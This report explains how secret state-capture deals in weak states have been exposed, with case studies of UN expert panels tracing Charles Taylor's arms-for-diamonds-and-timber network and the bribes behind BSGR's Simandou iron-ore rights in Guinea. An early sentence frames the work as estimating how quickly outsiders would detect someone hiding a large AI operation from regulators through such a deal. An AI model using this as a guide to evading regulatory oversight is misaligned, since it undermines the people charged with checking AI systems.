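# How covert capture arrangements in weak states have been exposed

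## Covert capture arrangements, the people who expose them, and how to measure the delay

A covert capture arrangement is a secret deal in which a state's rulers make some of its powers or assets available to an outside actor in return for private benefit or protection. The outside actor may be a company, an armed group, a criminal network or another government. It may want minerals, a monopoly or freedom from tax. When it mainly wants a protected place to operate, the deal is a hosting arrangement. These deals usually occur in weak states, because a few people there can commit the whole country, and the courts, auditors and newspapers that might object have little money or protection.

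Many such deals have come to light, some much sooner than others. Someone who wanted to hide a large AI operation from regulators could offer a poor government a similar deal, and the time it took to expose the older deals over ore, loans and soldiers gives some idea of how soon outsiders would notice.

### Bribes, concessions and alliances

International IDEA's *State capture* (2025) traces the term "state capture" to the 1990s, when private businesspeople in the new democracies of post-communist Eastern Europe were buying regulatory advantages from officials. Hellman and Kaufmann's *State Capture in Transition*, a submission to South Africa's public inquiry into state capture, distinguishes capture from what it calls administrative corruption. An importer who pays a customs officer to overlook a tariff is engaging in administrative corruption, because the bribe changes how a rule is applied,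 while one who pays a minister to remove the tariff from the law is engaging in capture, because the bribe changes the rule itself. On their account, the distinction does not depend on the size of the bribe or the rank of the person who takes it. The development organisation R4D likens capture to a privatisation of the rules.

A capture arrangement need not change the law, since a ruler can hand over a mine or an airstrip by order. It must involve an outsider, and the parties must hide at least part of the bargain. But two of Hellman and Kaufmann's observations still apply. The private party often holds more power than the official it pays, so the company may be the one applying pressure. And capture can be perfectly legal where it happens, because the people who sold the privilege also write the law, so anyone who looks only for a crime may find nothing. The Global Investigative Journalism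 Network's *Guide to Investigating Organized Crime in Africa* tells reporters to look for what defeats the purpose of a law as well as for what breaks it.

An open concession differs from covert capture because its terms are public. A government that licenses a foreign firm to mine gold, publishes the contract and puts the royalties in the treasury may have made a terrible bargain, but voters and lenders can read the terms. The same is true of a government that invites foreign troops under a published treaty. In a covert arrangement, people can usually see the mine or the soldiers but not the terms, such as who gets paid or what the president promised in exchange for his bodyguards. Sometimes the deal itself is also secret.

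### What a deal leaves behind

In a hypothetical case, the president of a small coastal country wants money abroad and a guard force that his own officers do not command. A foreign mining company wants the gold in the interior and a port to ship it from.

In January 2010 a lawyer registers a company on an island with a discreet registry. It has no staff and no trade, so it is a shell company, which FATF and Egmont Group (2021) define as an incorporated company without independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business or employees. (FATF, the Financial Action Task Force, sets international standards against money laundering; the Egmont Group links national financial intelligence units.) A front company, by contrast, does real business and uses it as a disguise. The island papers list the president's cousin as the shell's owner. But the president decides where its money goes, which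 makes him the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company regardless of whose name is on the papers.

In June 2010 the mining company signs a "consultancy agreement" with the shell. In January 2011 the president issues a decree that grants the company the gold and exempts it from tax for thirty years. That April the first five million dollars reach the shell's account at a bank in a third country. Over the following year the company fences off the port, flies in guards and starts shipping.

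Nearly every step produces records or witnesses. The parties sign a written agreement because neither trusts the other. The company wants proof to show the next president, and its lenders will ask for a copy. When the parties pay, the bank logs the transfer and keeps a file on whoever opened the account. Customs officers and judges need to know about the decree to apply it, so it tends to be published in the official gazette. Guards, drivers and cooks can tell relatives or phone others about what they see. Construction shows up on satellite images. GIJN notes that a ship keeps the same seven-digit number from construction to demolition, and that public websites track ships and aircraft. However, crews can switch their trackers off, and registries in places such as Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands make owners hard to identify.

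The records that are easiest to see prove the least. A satellite image of a fenced port doesn't show who owns the shell company, and the bank file that would settle the question is confidential. FATF and Egmont Group found that most beneficial owners combined layers of companies with intermediaries or straw men (the cousin, here), but that many also kept some direct control, which gives investigators something to trace. A standard that FATF agreed in 2022 requires countries to ensure that competent authorities can get accurate, current information on companies' true owners, and FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) explains how to comply. Competent authorities include prosecutors and financial investigators but not reporters, and in the invented country the prosecutors work for the president.

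### Who goes looking, and what they can demand

Journalists cannot compel anyone to cooperate. They search company registers, court files, gazettes and databases of earlier leaks, and they write to the people involved, who may ignore them or sue. They can work across borders more easily than police can. A reporter can team up with a colleague in another country by making a phone call, whereas GIJN describes police as confined to national borders and dependent on foreign cooperation that often never comes. Journalists also benefit when business partners sue each other in a country with strong disclosure rules, because the court can force the partners to disclose files that no journalist could have requested.

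The reporters closest to a deal run the greatest risk. GIJN's *African Investigative Journalism Takes on the Kleptocrats*, by an editor who coordinates a group of African investigative reporters, describes a Cameroonian weekly that went bankrupt after it accused political leaders of plundering forests. Advertisers withdrew, a smear campaign followed, and the cost of a new publishing licence rose sharply. The article also reports that Congolese intelligence agents kidnapped the reporter Eric Mwamba in Kinshasa and took his computer, money and papers. The group investigates in Africa and publishes worldwide, partly because of these risks and partly to have more effect. The Nigerian editor Idris Akinbajo told the group, "Our leaders will only listen if our stories are published in the West."

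A leaked trove is a large body of internal records that someone gives to journalists or investigators without the owner's consent. The Panama Papers, the files of a Panamanian law firm, are a famous example. Whoever holds a trove can read the bank file that everyone else can only guess at. But a trove covers one bank or one law firm, and the holder cannot compel anyone to hand over missing pages. The source may not leak the records until years after the payments. The holder also has to establish that the files are genuine and, as GIJN advises, ask why they were leaked.

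Researchers at non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have no more legal power than journalists, but they can investigate one company or country for years, long after a newspaper would have moved on. GIJN cites the South African group Open Secrets, whose series *The Enablers* set out how banks and lawyers helped move public money out of reach. NGOs can also give a file to a foreign prosecutor and campaign until someone examines it, but campaigning lets the accused dismiss the research as advocacy.

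United Nations panels of experts look the most powerful of the four. A panel is a small independent team that reports to a Security Council sanctions committee, and one panel's work in Liberia shows the method used to its fullest. Panel members have a mandate from the council and limited legal immunity, and they can travel to the country and send written questions to governments and companies. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, notes that panels have no subpoena power to compel answers, and that the North Korea panel reported in 2016 that about 40% of its requests to member states had gone unanswered. The work can be deadly. In 2017 two members of the team on the Democratic Republic of Congo died during field research in Kasai, and a UN board of inquiry concluded that militia members had murdered them.

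A panel's conclusions are also weaker than a verdict. Kapoor cites one specialist who puts the standard of proof near a preponderance of evidence, well short of "beyond reasonable doubt". UN lawyers reportedly advise panels to have two independent sources for each allegation, but it is unclear how consistently they do. Even so, several Western donors suspended aid to Rwanda after a 2012 report accused it of breaching the arms embargo on Congo, an accusation Rwanda disputed. Prosecutors in the Netherlands and Belgium have also used panel reports in criminal cases.

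The larger weakness is political, because panels exist only where the council has imposed sanctions and agreed to monitor them. In June 2024, by Kapoor's count, nine expert bodies served ten of fourteen sanctions committees. Most weak states have no panel. The council usually renews each mandate yearly, any permanent member can veto the renewal, and any council member can block an individual expert without giving a reason. Russia used its veto to end the Mali sanctions and their panel in 2023, and the North Korea panel in 2024. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed another year for the Iran panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The two governments say the sanctions lapsed in October 2025, leaving nothing to monitor. The United States accused them of preventing independent scrutiny.

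Delaying appointments can achieve some of what a veto would, with less publicity. Security Council Report's *Central African Republic* (2026) recounts that Russia put a six-month hold on appointments to the panel for that country. The experts started in March and April 2026. Their midterm report, due on 31 January, reached the committee on 8 June as a one-page explanation of its lateness, and the final report followed two days later. In late July the UN was apparently still considering whom to appoint as an expert on natural resources, the post that matters most for a deal paid in gold.

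None of the four can force a bank to hand over its records. Police and prosecutors can, using search warrants, subpoenas and requests to colleagues abroad. But the local police usually answer to the people who made the deal, so many investigations wait on police in another country through which the money passed. Auditors can refuse to sign a company's accounts until they see the contracts, but they depend heavily on what the client shows them.

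Creditors and donors get answers without warrants because they can withhold the next payment. GIJN's essay on the kleptocrats gives an example. Zack Tawiah, a Ghanaian reporter investigating missing malaria aid, made the four-hour bus journey to the capital five times for interviews he had arranged with health officials, and found the door closed each time. When a manager at the Global Fund, which pays for much malaria treatment, rang the health minister over an Easter weekend, the minister came at once with his entire staff.

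### Four dates

To compare one deal with another, it helps to fix the same four dates for each. The invented case continues in the last column.

| Date | What must have happened | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The parties agree the exchange or begin to carry it out | June 2010: the consultancy agreement |
| First public report of substance | Someone publishes who the outside actor is, what it gets and what the rulers get | June 2014: a newspaper, citing an unnamed banker, links the gold rights to payments to the cousin's company |
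| Documentary proof | Published contracts, payment records, messages or images establish the deal without relying on an unnamed source | February 2016: a leak of the bank's records |
| Official finding | A court, government inquiry or UN body concludes that the arrangement existed | November 2019: a court in the bank's home country |

The exposure delay is the time from the start to the first public report of substance, which is four years here. The later dates show how long it took to turn a credible story into something that a lender or a court could rely on. Some of these dates can coincide. Leaked files can provide the first report and the proof on the same day, and a UN panel's report can be both the first news of a deal and an official finding about it. Some deals never reach the fourth date. An inquiry can make an official finding that a deal existed without anyone being tried or convicted.

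Suppose that in 2012 an opposition radio station in the invented country had announced that the president had "sold the port to foreigners". This would not count as a first report because it names no company or price, so nobody could check it or act on it. People spread such rumours about almost every ruler, including honest ones, and counting them would credit lucky guesses and reduce the measured delay to almost nothing everywhere. The drawback of excluding them is that the rumour may have been right. GIJN's essay says that people in Cameroon already know and are already angry. Exposure delay measures the time until an outsider could have learned what the deal was, which may be long after the dockworkers learned it.

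The start date is disputed more than the other three. The invented deal stayed hidden for four years and five months if we count from the shell's registration in January 2010, and for three years and two months if we count from the first payment in April 2011. The agreement of June 2010 is the better choice, because registration alone is only preparation. But investigators often learn of a payment years before they see the agreement behind it, if they ever see it, and counting from the payment gives only a minimum delay. A company may also insist that it paid for honest consultancy and that no arrangement ever started, and where no court has ruled, the existence of the arrangement is still an allegation.

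## Liberia: how UN experts traced arms paid for with diamonds and timber

Charles Taylor started a civil war in Liberia in December 1989, and the Security Council banned arms deliveries to the country in 1992. Taylor became president in 1997. That year the Council also placed an embargo on the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel army that Taylor backed in neighbouring Sierra Leone. The RUF funded itself with diamonds and cut the hands off civilians. To arm his own forces and the RUF despite the embargoes, Taylor needed people who could buy weapons in another country's name, aircraft to move the weapons, and money that never passed through the treasury.

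Taylor could pay with forest land, passports and official favours. Global Witness, a London-based environmental and human rights group, reported that he gave the Oriental Timber Company 1.44 million hectares, nearly half the area of Belgium. The company's head was Guus Kouwenhoven, a Dutchman who managed a hotel in the capital, Monrovia. Leonid Minin, an Israeli businessman from Odessa, also had a logging company in Liberia. According to The Perspective's *UN New Task*, two of Taylor's ministers signed an agreement acknowledging that the state owed Minin's company $2 million, with no explanation of what the company had done to earn it.

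Five UN experts described what Taylor got in return in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2000). Timber brought him a large income that appeared in no budget. Minin's private jet carried weapons and for a time was also the presidential plane. Kouwenhoven handled the logistics of many arms deals. Trucks took guns towards Sierra Leone along the logging roads, and diamonds came back the other way. The experts estimated that the RUF earned between $25 million and $125 million a year from diamonds, and concluded that most of the stones left Sierra Leone through Liberia with the permission of officials at the highest level.

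### Sixty-eight tons of weapons

The Secretary-General appointed the panel on 2 August 2000, four weeks after the Security Council asked for one. Its chairman was from Cameroon, and its other members were an aviation specialist, an Interpol officer, the Belgian arms-transport researcher Johan Peleman and the Canadian diamond expert Ian Smillie. They first met on 21 August and signed their report on 14 December.

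Their best-documented case began with a tip about a shipment of Ukrainian arms. Smillie testified at Taylor's later trial that the tip came from a separate UN panel on Angola (International Justice Monitor, 2008). Ukraine's government had already given its papers on the sale to UN sanctions committees in April and June 1999, and it confirmed them when a panel member visited. The crucial document was an end-user certificate, in which a government promises the seller that it will keep the weapons. The head of Burkina Faso's presidential guard had signed it on 10 February 1999. It allowed a company in Gibraltar to buy arms for the sole use of Burkina Faso's defence ministry. Ukraine relied on that promise to license the sale, and on 13 March a cargo plane landed 68 tons of weapons, including surface-to-air missiles, in the Burkinabe capital, Ouagadougou.

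Burkina Faso denied sending the weapons on, and its officials showed the panel some weapons they said were from the shipment. To check this, the experts went to the air-traffic office in Conakry, Guinea, that kept the region's flight records. Minin's jet, a BAC-111 registered in the Cayman Islands, had arrived in Liberia from Ibiza on 8 March. Two days after the cargo landed, the jet left Monrovia for Ouagadougou. It flew back to Liberia on 16, 19 and 25 March, then collected the part of the load that had gone by truck to Bobo-Dioulasso, Burkina Faso's second city. It returned to Spain on 31 March. The jet's luxury cabin had little room for crates, so the smugglers needed many trips, which all added to the flight records.

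Flight records show where an aircraft went but not what it carried, so to identify the cargo the panel relied on photographs of the jet being loaded, eyewitnesses in both countries and people who had been aboard. Police and intelligence agencies corroborated this evidence. Burkina Faso later admitted to UN investigators that the arms had gone to Liberia, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2002), an American investigative newsroom.

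The panel also learned from answers contradicted by other evidence. When it asked Liberia which aircraft were on its register, the transport ministry listed seven, but the experts had already identified more than fifteen others. Officials at the ministry also told the experts that they had never heard of Sanjivan Ruprah, an arms dealer. Yet in November 1999 the transport minister had appointed him in writing as Liberia's worldwide civil aviation agent, and Ruprah travelled on a Liberian diplomatic passport under another name. Fred Rindel, a retired South African officer who trained Taylor's security unit, told the panel that he had never had anything to do with diamonds in Liberia, but Liberia's minister of mines said that Rindel had been involved in a diamond project with Taylor's son.

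In July 2000 an Ilyushin with Liberian markings asked to land in Conakry with seven tons of "spare parts". Guinea had no record of the company named as the customer, and neither Liberia nor the International Civil Aviation Organization listed the aircraft. The panel suspected that its operators kept switching registration numbers, which made the plane practically impossible to trace. Minin's jet was easier to trace because it kept the same registration.

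### The papers in room 341

On 5 August 2000, three days after the panel's appointment, police near Milan raided a hotel room, acting on a tip about cocaine. They found Minin, 58 grams of cocaine and, by Frontline World's count, 1,500 documents in seven languages. They did not know who he was. They took weeks to learn that five countries were investigating him, and longer to work out what the papers meant. Italy's national police had compiled a report on him in 1998, but it dealt with oil and organised crime and did not link him to Africa.

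Some of the papers supported the panel's findings. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a summary of the jet's flights matched the UN account of March 1999 and described the loads as "Liberian Gov Cargo". Photographs showed the jet at Bobo-Dioulasso and the inside of a plane full of weapons boxes. The panel had published its account before Peleman gave the Milan-area prosecutor a statement in January 2001, so the two investigations probably identified the same flights independently, although the panel did have police sources it didn't name.

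The papers also documented a second deal, for 113 tons of ammunition. Ukraine had sold it to Côte d'Ivoire in July 2000, and the dealers then flew most of it on to Liberia. Minin followed the delivery by fax from his hotel in Bulgaria. The prosecutor obtained a payment order that, unlike the flight records, connected Minin's money to the arms supplier. In it, Minin told his Swiss bank to pay $850,000 to the supplier's account in Cyprus for the "purchase of engineering for a wood industry".

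Minin said that the weapons papers were photocopies from magazines and that he had obtained the Ivorian certificate by accident. "I do not and have never been concerned with weapon trading," he said. A judge called his explanation hardly credible. An Ivorian diplomat testified that the certificate was a forgery, but Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001), drawing on the UN's findings, described Côte d'Ivoire's ruler, General Robert Gueï, as a party to the scheme. Prosecutors charged Minin with arms trafficking in June 2001. Amnesty International's *Arms Out of Control* (2003) reported that Italian courts had released him.

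### Money from the forests

In March 2001 the Secretary-General appointed a second panel, this time on Liberia itself, again chaired by Martin Chungong Ayafor. The United Nations' *Expert Panel on Liberia Presents Report to Security Council* (2001) lists the evidence he described when he presented the panel's report that November, including contracts, requests to cross other countries' airspace, cargo manifests, pilots' logbooks and insurance papers. The panel had also identified bank accounts that financed the arms shipments, and it concluded that the money between 1999 and 2001 came mainly from spending outside the budget. Liberia's shipping registry, which foreign shipowners used for its light regulation, supplied about a quarter of government revenue. The experts called the bureau in charge of it "little more than a cash extraction operation" and a cover for hidden spending.

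The panel also had evidence, as Global Witness pointed out, that Oriental Timber's parent company arranged a $500,000 payment for arms. A company may not know how a government spends the royalties it receives, but it's much harder for a company to claim not to know about a payment to an arms supplier.

Global Witness had been investigating the logging trade. It followed the logs to their buyers, including through French seaports in March 2001, and used Liberia's own forestry figures to identify them. It reported that China took 46.4% of Liberia's timber exports in the first half of 2000 and France 17.9%. The Perspective's *West African Arms Trafficking And Mercenary Activities Supported By The Liberian Government* carried Global Witness's later report that most arms shipments were arriving by sea at two ports that logging companies controlled. The flight records in Conakry could not have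 revealed this route.

Global Witness's estimate of the sums involved is less reliable. In a release for its report *Taylor-made*, it put the timber industry's profits at more than $100 million a year. But the export shares and values it gave for China and France imply total sales of roughly $28 million to $39 million in half a year, too little to yield such profits. Either a lot of timber went unrecorded, as the UN experts also believed, or the estimate was too high.

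Global Witness wanted a complete timber embargo and argued that it would hurt Taylor's circle far more than ordinary Liberians. A UN humanitarian official told the council that a ban would deprive 90,000 people of their main means of support. The Liberia panel recommended a ban on unprocessed logs only, starting in July 2002. Global Witness criticised this proposal for letting the trade continue in the meantime.

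### Two years, at least

| Date | Liberia |
|---|---|
| Start | By 22 December 1998, when Minin's jet carried arms from Niger to Monrovia |
| First public report of substance | 20 December 2000: the Sierra Leone panel's report |
| Documentary proof | 26 October 2001: the Liberia panel's report |
| Official finding | 20 December 2000: the Sierra Leone panel's report |

The exposure delay was therefore at least about two years. The first panel wrote that Taylor's circle had hired foreign businessmen for covert operations even before he became president, but gave no date for the first bargain.

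Human Rights Watch had called for an inquiry into the Burkina Faso shipment in March 2000. It later said it had reported that year that the cargo went on to Liberia under false cover from Burkina Faso, but it credited the panel with documenting Minin's role. The panel was the first to connect the dealers, the timber and Taylor's income, but it kept many of its sources secret, so the table dates documentary proof to the second report. The catalogue entry for that report, the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 26 October 2001* (2001), lists copies of some of the evidence among the report's annexes.

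Much of the delay came before the panel existed. Ukraine's papers on the sale were in UN files by June 1999, but the Security Council did not ask for a panel until July 2000. The panel needed less than four months once it met.

### Sanctions and a very long prosecution

In March 2001 the Security Council tightened the arms embargo, banned Liberian diamonds and barred senior officials from travelling, but it did not ban Liberian timber until 2003. According to Global Witness, the main objectors to timber sanctions were China and France, which bought most of the wood.

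Exposure made the trade harder but did not end it. Fewer stones labelled as Liberian reached the market, and the travel ban generally worked. Liberia also reported that it had frozen a savings account belonging to the RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh, which held $500, according to the UN Security Council (2001). Ayafor told the council that some smuggling operations had stopped, but that airlines had moved and key people had changed their addresses and phone numbers. In October 2002 a new panel reported that another 200 tons of weapons had arrived, mostly from old Yugoslav stocks. The smugglers had used two sets of papers, one giving Nigeria as the destination and the other declaring "mining drilling equipment" for Liberia (UN News, 2002).

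Taylor resigned in August 2003, as rebels closed in on Monrovia. In 2012 the Special Court for Sierra Leone convicted him of aiding the RUF's crimes and sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

Kouwenhoven's case took longer. Dutch prosecutors began proceedings in 2005, and in 2006 a court in The Hague sentenced him to eight years for breaking the arms embargo but acquitted him of war crimes. An appeal court acquitted him of all charges in 2008, but the Dutch Supreme Court ordered a new appeal. In April 2017 judges in Den Bosch sentenced him to 19 years. The Dutch Prosecution Service's *Guus K. arrested in South Africa* (2017) summarises his crimes as illicit arms trafficking and complicity in war crimes in Liberia and Guinea. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in December 2018. NL Times' *South African court won't extradite Dutch arms dealer tied to Charles Taylor* (2020) reports that the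 court found he had arranged storage, trucks and drivers. The UN panel had described much the same role in December 2000.

He never served the sentence. He was living in Cape Town when he was arrested in December 2017, and a court there granted him bail. A South African court refused to extradite him in February 2020, another court reversed that decision in December, and he lost a further appeal in September 2021. He died in Cape Town on 10 September 2026. Daily Maverick's *Honoured in Constantia, reviled in Liberia* (2026) reports that he called himself the target of a Dutch witch-hunt.

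### What a panel can do, and who can stop it

The panels on Sierra Leone and Liberia had no subpoena power, so they depended on people who had some reason to help. Ukraine handed over its sales papers because they supported its claim to have been deceived. But when the first panel asked trading countries for their diamond statistics, the Gambia, Côte d'Ivoire and the United Arab Emirates sent nothing, despite reminders. Victor Bout, a trafficker whose planes had brought helicopters and missiles to Liberia, based many of his airlines in the Emirates.

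The first panel had no legal powers, so it required at least two credible and independent sources for every finding and said its experts would put allegations to the accused wherever possible. The Liberia panel left out evidence that fell short of its standard, including some on ammunition supplies to armed groups in the region. Such rules can make a report reliable enough for sanctions, but they cannot produce a conviction. Kouwenhoven was acquitted in 2008, more than seven years after the first panel had named him.

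Taylor had a right of reply but could not block the experts' findings. He told them that he was a close friend of Sankoh's and denied giving the RUF weapons, training or shelter. They printed the denial, followed by what they called "unequivocal and overwhelming evidence" against it. When the second report came out, Liberia's foreign minister told the council that it was irrelevant because it covered events before the new sanctions. This objection did not explain the flights and payments.

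Other governments had more influence over what happened next. In December 2000, Wurst (2000) reported, citing sources close to the council's talks, that Ukraine was blocking formal consideration of the first panel's report, which named Ukrainian nationals as smugglers. The report was already public, so Ukraine could delay the response but not conceal the findings. A year later, Singapore's representative asked the council what the point of collecting evidence was if nobody acted on it. She said a country under investigation needed to behave only while its panel existed.

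Interviews established what Minin's jet was carrying, but interviewing witnesses is also the most dangerous part of a UN expert's work. Two experts, Michael Sharp, an American, and Zaida Catalán, a Swede, were killed in Congo in March 2017 while travelling by motorbike with an interpreter to interview people about the fighting in Kasai. Experts can request flight records from the capital, but they usually have to travel to interview the people who watched the crates being unloaded.

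It also helped the panel that neither China nor France used its veto to protect Taylor, although both protected the timber trade for two years. Later panels have investigated the Wagner Group's mines in the Central African Republic and an airfield in Chad allegedly used to supply Sudan's war. In such cases, a powerful government may back the outside actor. Russia has already used its veto to end the panels on Mali and North Korea. Late appointments can weaken the remaining panels without a vote, as can cash shortages in the UN's regular budget, which funds them.

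## Guinea: the bribes behind the Simandou iron-ore rights

A foreign company obtained rights to one of the world's richest iron-ore deposits in Guinea, Liberia's northern neighbour, when no UN panel was investigating the country. The evidence of how the company got the rights came from a new government, a group of campaigners, and the late president's widow, who wore a microphone for the FBI.

Simandou is a mountain range in south-eastern Guinea, where the mining company Rio Tinto had held exploration rights since 1997. In February 2006 BSG Resources (BSGR), the mining group of the French-Israeli businessman Beny Steinmetz, received permits for land to the north and south of Rio Tinto's area. In July 2008 the government withdrew Rio Tinto's concession, and on 9 December it gave BSGR the northern half, known as Blocks 1 and 2. President Lansana Conté, who had ruled since a coup in 1984, died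 two weeks later.

BSGR paid nothing for the rights. In April 2010 it sold 51% of its Guinean business to the Brazilian miner Vale for $2.5 billion, with $500 million due immediately. Global Witness' *Damning video and contracts show BSGR was lying in Guinea mining scandal* (2013) compares that price with the $160 million BSGR said it had invested and with Guinea's state budget of $1.2 billion that year.

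Swiss courts have since convicted Steinmetz of bribery, but he maintains that he is innocent. The most detailed public account of the deal is *Award* (2022), a 360-page decision by three arbitrators at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). BSGR brought the case to challenge Guinea's cancellation of the company's rights.

### A shell company sold for $1,500

BSGR entered Guinea through three traders, Frédéric Cilins, Michael Noy and Avraham Lev Ran, who did business in West Africa but had no mining experience. Cilins got to know Mamadie Touré, then in her early twenties, whom the arbitrators found to be President Conté's fourth wife. On 1 December 2005 Cilins discussed Simandou with Conté while she was in the room. Conté lent BSGR his helicopter to look at the deposits. Touré later told American investigators that Cilins had offered to share $12 million among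 Guineans, including ministers and herself, if BSGR got its permits.

The written deals were made through Pentler Holdings, a shell company in the British Virgin Islands. Onyx, which did the back-office work for Steinmetz's companies, set up Pentler in October 2005. On 13 February 2006, a week after the first permits, Onyx sold Pentler to the three traders for $1,500. The next day BSGR promised Pentler 17.65% of its Guinean subsidiary and $19.5 million in success fees, payable in stages as the project advanced.

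On 20 February Pentler signed most of this away. Touré got a third of Pentler, equal to 5% of the Simandou project, without investing anything. Her half-brother, a journalist, and a man named Aboubacar Bah were to share $12,025,000, close to the $12 million she remembered. Another associate was to get $2,975,000. These fees totalled $15 million, the sum BSGR had promised Pentler for the same stretches of Simandou.

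BSGR said it had known nothing about Pentler's contracts with third parties. But its chief operating officer had a draft of one, dated 17 January 2006, on his laptop. In the draft, an unnamed "Company" that would explore and mine Simandou was to pay Bah and the half-brother; Pentler took its place in the signed version. The arbitrators concluded that BSGR had used Pentler as a conduit to pay intermediaries while hiding its own part.

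It's harder to say when the arrangement began. Global Witness found a later document that mentioned a "collaboration contract" with Touré from 2005, but Pentler did not exist until the last nine weeks of that year. The dates on Pentler's papers may also be unreliable. The Onyx director Sandra Merloni-Horemans testified that, on instructions from BSGR's managers, she had backdated an agreement between Pentler and another Steinmetz company to 15 October 2005, 13 days before Pentler was registered.

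### Invoices for bulldozers

The first large payment that the arbitrators traced to Touré went through Ghassan Boutros, an equipment dealer in Guinea. In August 2009 BSGR's finance specialist, Joseph Tchelet, ordered a transfer of $1.3 million to Boutros as a "consulting fee". Boutros issued an invoice for two Caterpillar machines and a generator. Ten days later Touré's company, Matinda, invoiced Boutros $998,000 for Caterpillars, and on 3 September Boutros told his bank to pay it.

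The arbitrators found no evidence that anyone had delivered the machines. BSGR's August expense report listed the $1.3 million under consultants and nothing under vehicles. Touré said she spent part of her money on a house in Jacksonville, Florida.

A second million followed in February 2010, and that May $2 million in cash went into her account in Conakry. Boutros signed the deposit slip. He told a Swiss prosecutor that he had signed it for a man who had no identity card, and that he had believed the account was BSGR's.

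By then Touré had learned from the Vale sale how much her help was worth. According to *Suíça condena à prisão ex-parceiro da Vale que contratou parecer de Moro*, a report on the Geneva trial in the Brazilian newspaper Gazeta, she felt cheated, threatened to go public and received a further $5.5 million. Pentler signed a contract with her for that amount on 3 August 2010. She received the money over the next two years by cheque, by wire from Israel, and through a bank in Conakry and a company run by a Florida lawyer.

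A tally kept by the traders was stronger evidence of the link between these payments than any single bank record. In June 2011 Noy emailed Cilins a list with two columns of sums, one headed "Mamadi" and the other "Yossi", Tchelet's nickname. BSGR said the second column recorded legitimate payments to Pentler. The arbitrators matched many of the entries to transfers and decided that BSGR had funded what Touré received.

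### One set of bribes, several totals

Published figures for what Touré received run from $2.4 million to about $10 million. They overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Amount | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $2.4 million | A receipt signed by Touré, seen by Global Witness | Money from Pentler; undated |
| $5.3 million | US authorities | Bribes they allege she received |
| $8.5 million | Geneva appeal court | Payments to her after a promise to Conté |
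| $9.4 million | ICSID arbitrators | Payments from August 2009 to May 2012 |
| About $10 million | Swiss indictment | Payments alleged by prosecutors |

The $2.4 million receipt probably belongs to the second round of payments. Global Witness also saw an undated "termination contract" that promised Touré's company $3.1 million. One source placed this contract in July 2010. The two sums add up to $5.5 million, the price in the August 2010 contract, so they look like parts of one settlement.

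The American figure comes from *Lansana Conté*, a profile by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. It is close to the $5,234,391 that the arbitrators could prove with wire transfers and cheques. That may be a coincidence, but an investigator who counted only payments in bank records would have arrived at about this number. The arbitrators reached their full total of $9,419,200 by adding payments they inferred from Noy's email, internal instructions and testimony.

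The Swiss figure of $8.5 million is the one that a criminal court has accepted. The Geneva Court of Justice's *Procédure pénale dirigée contre Benjamin STEINMETZ et deux autres prévenus* (2023) says that the defendants promised Conté payments for his fourth wife and then paid her that amount. Prosecutors had put the total at roughly $10 million.

None of these totals includes everything Touré said she was given. The arbitrators refused to count $200,000 in cash and a necklace because the only evidence for them was her word. BSGR also gave the president a gold-plated, diamond-studded model car, which the arbitrators declined to treat as a bribe.

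### The first new government kept the secret

The deal stayed hidden after Conté died and army officers took power. In 2009 their mines minister, Mahmoud Thiam, confirmed BSGR's permits for Blocks 1 and 2. BSGR paid $15,425 towards his travel, including a trip to the wedding of Steinmetz's daughter in Tel Aviv. It also paid $1,000 to each of the 20 officials negotiating its mining agreement. The company called these standard daily allowances, but a former prime minister testified that they were neither customary nor legal.

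Several people already knew enough to reveal the scheme. In November 2009 Bah wrote to BSGR demanding $15.2 million under his 2006 contract and threatening to sue. BSGR accused him of extortion, and the dispute stayed private. Bah later turned down an offer of $1 million, and the arbitrators found no sign that he ever got the rest.

Vale could not find the deal either, even though it was about to spend $2.5 billion. During Vale's checks, BSGR said that no intermediary had helped with the permit applications and did not disclose Pentler's role. Tchelet had also told colleagues to speak to him before sending anyone in Guinea anything about payments to Pentler.

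Alpha Condé, a veteran opposition leader, won the presidency at the end of 2010 and promised to fight corruption. His government adopted a new mining code in 2011 and set up a committee in March 2012 to review mining contracts. On 30 October 2012 the committee wrote to BSGR's joint venture with Vale, accusing BSGR of winning its rights through bribery. Global Witness publicly called for answers on 9 November.

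Unlike journalists, the new government had the ministries' files, could cancel the permits and could ask other states for help. Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* reports that Geneva prosecutors took up the case in August 2013 after a request from Guinea.

But Condé's government had its own interest in the outcome. Guinea itself told the arbitrators that in February 2011 Condé had offered to approve the sale to Vale in return for half the price. BSGR called this an improper attempt to take $1.25 billion. In 2013 Guinea jailed two of BSGR's local employees for more than seven months, and a West African regional court later ordered the government to compensate them for arbitrary detention.

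### The conversation at Jacksonville airport

Touré had moved to Florida after her husband died, which put her within reach of American investigators. She agreed to cooperate only after the FBI had begun investigating her. Agents recorded Cilins talking to her at Jacksonville airport on 25 March, 11 April and 14 April 2013. He offered her money to destroy her contracts and sign a statement that she'd had nothing to do with Simandou. Global Witness' *Guinea's "deal of the century"* says he offered millions of dollars and told her that the orders came from Steinmetz.

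The FBI arrested him on 14 April. He pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and received a two-year sentence and a $75,000 fine. According to *Switzerland*, a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), he has always insisted he was not acting on Steinmetz's instructions, despite what he said on the recording. Steinmetz acknowledged knowing about the trip but said he had only wanted a truthful declaration from Touré. The arbitrators concluded that Steinmetz had wanted the evidence destroyed.

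Five days after the arrest, Global Witness described the contracts and posted a video. BSGR had told the review committee that it had never approached Touré about Simandou. The video, from a company event in September 2006, showed her among BSGR executives while one of them announced plans to drill. One contract, dated 27 February 2008, promised a $4 million commission for obtaining Blocks 1 and 2. BSGR said the contracts were fabricated.

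BSGR then went after the campaigners' sources, using Britain's Data Protection Act to try to make Global Witness hand over its material. The dispute lasted until December 2014, when the Information Commissioner's Office decided against the company. If BSGR had won, people with documents about other deals would have had good reason not to share them.

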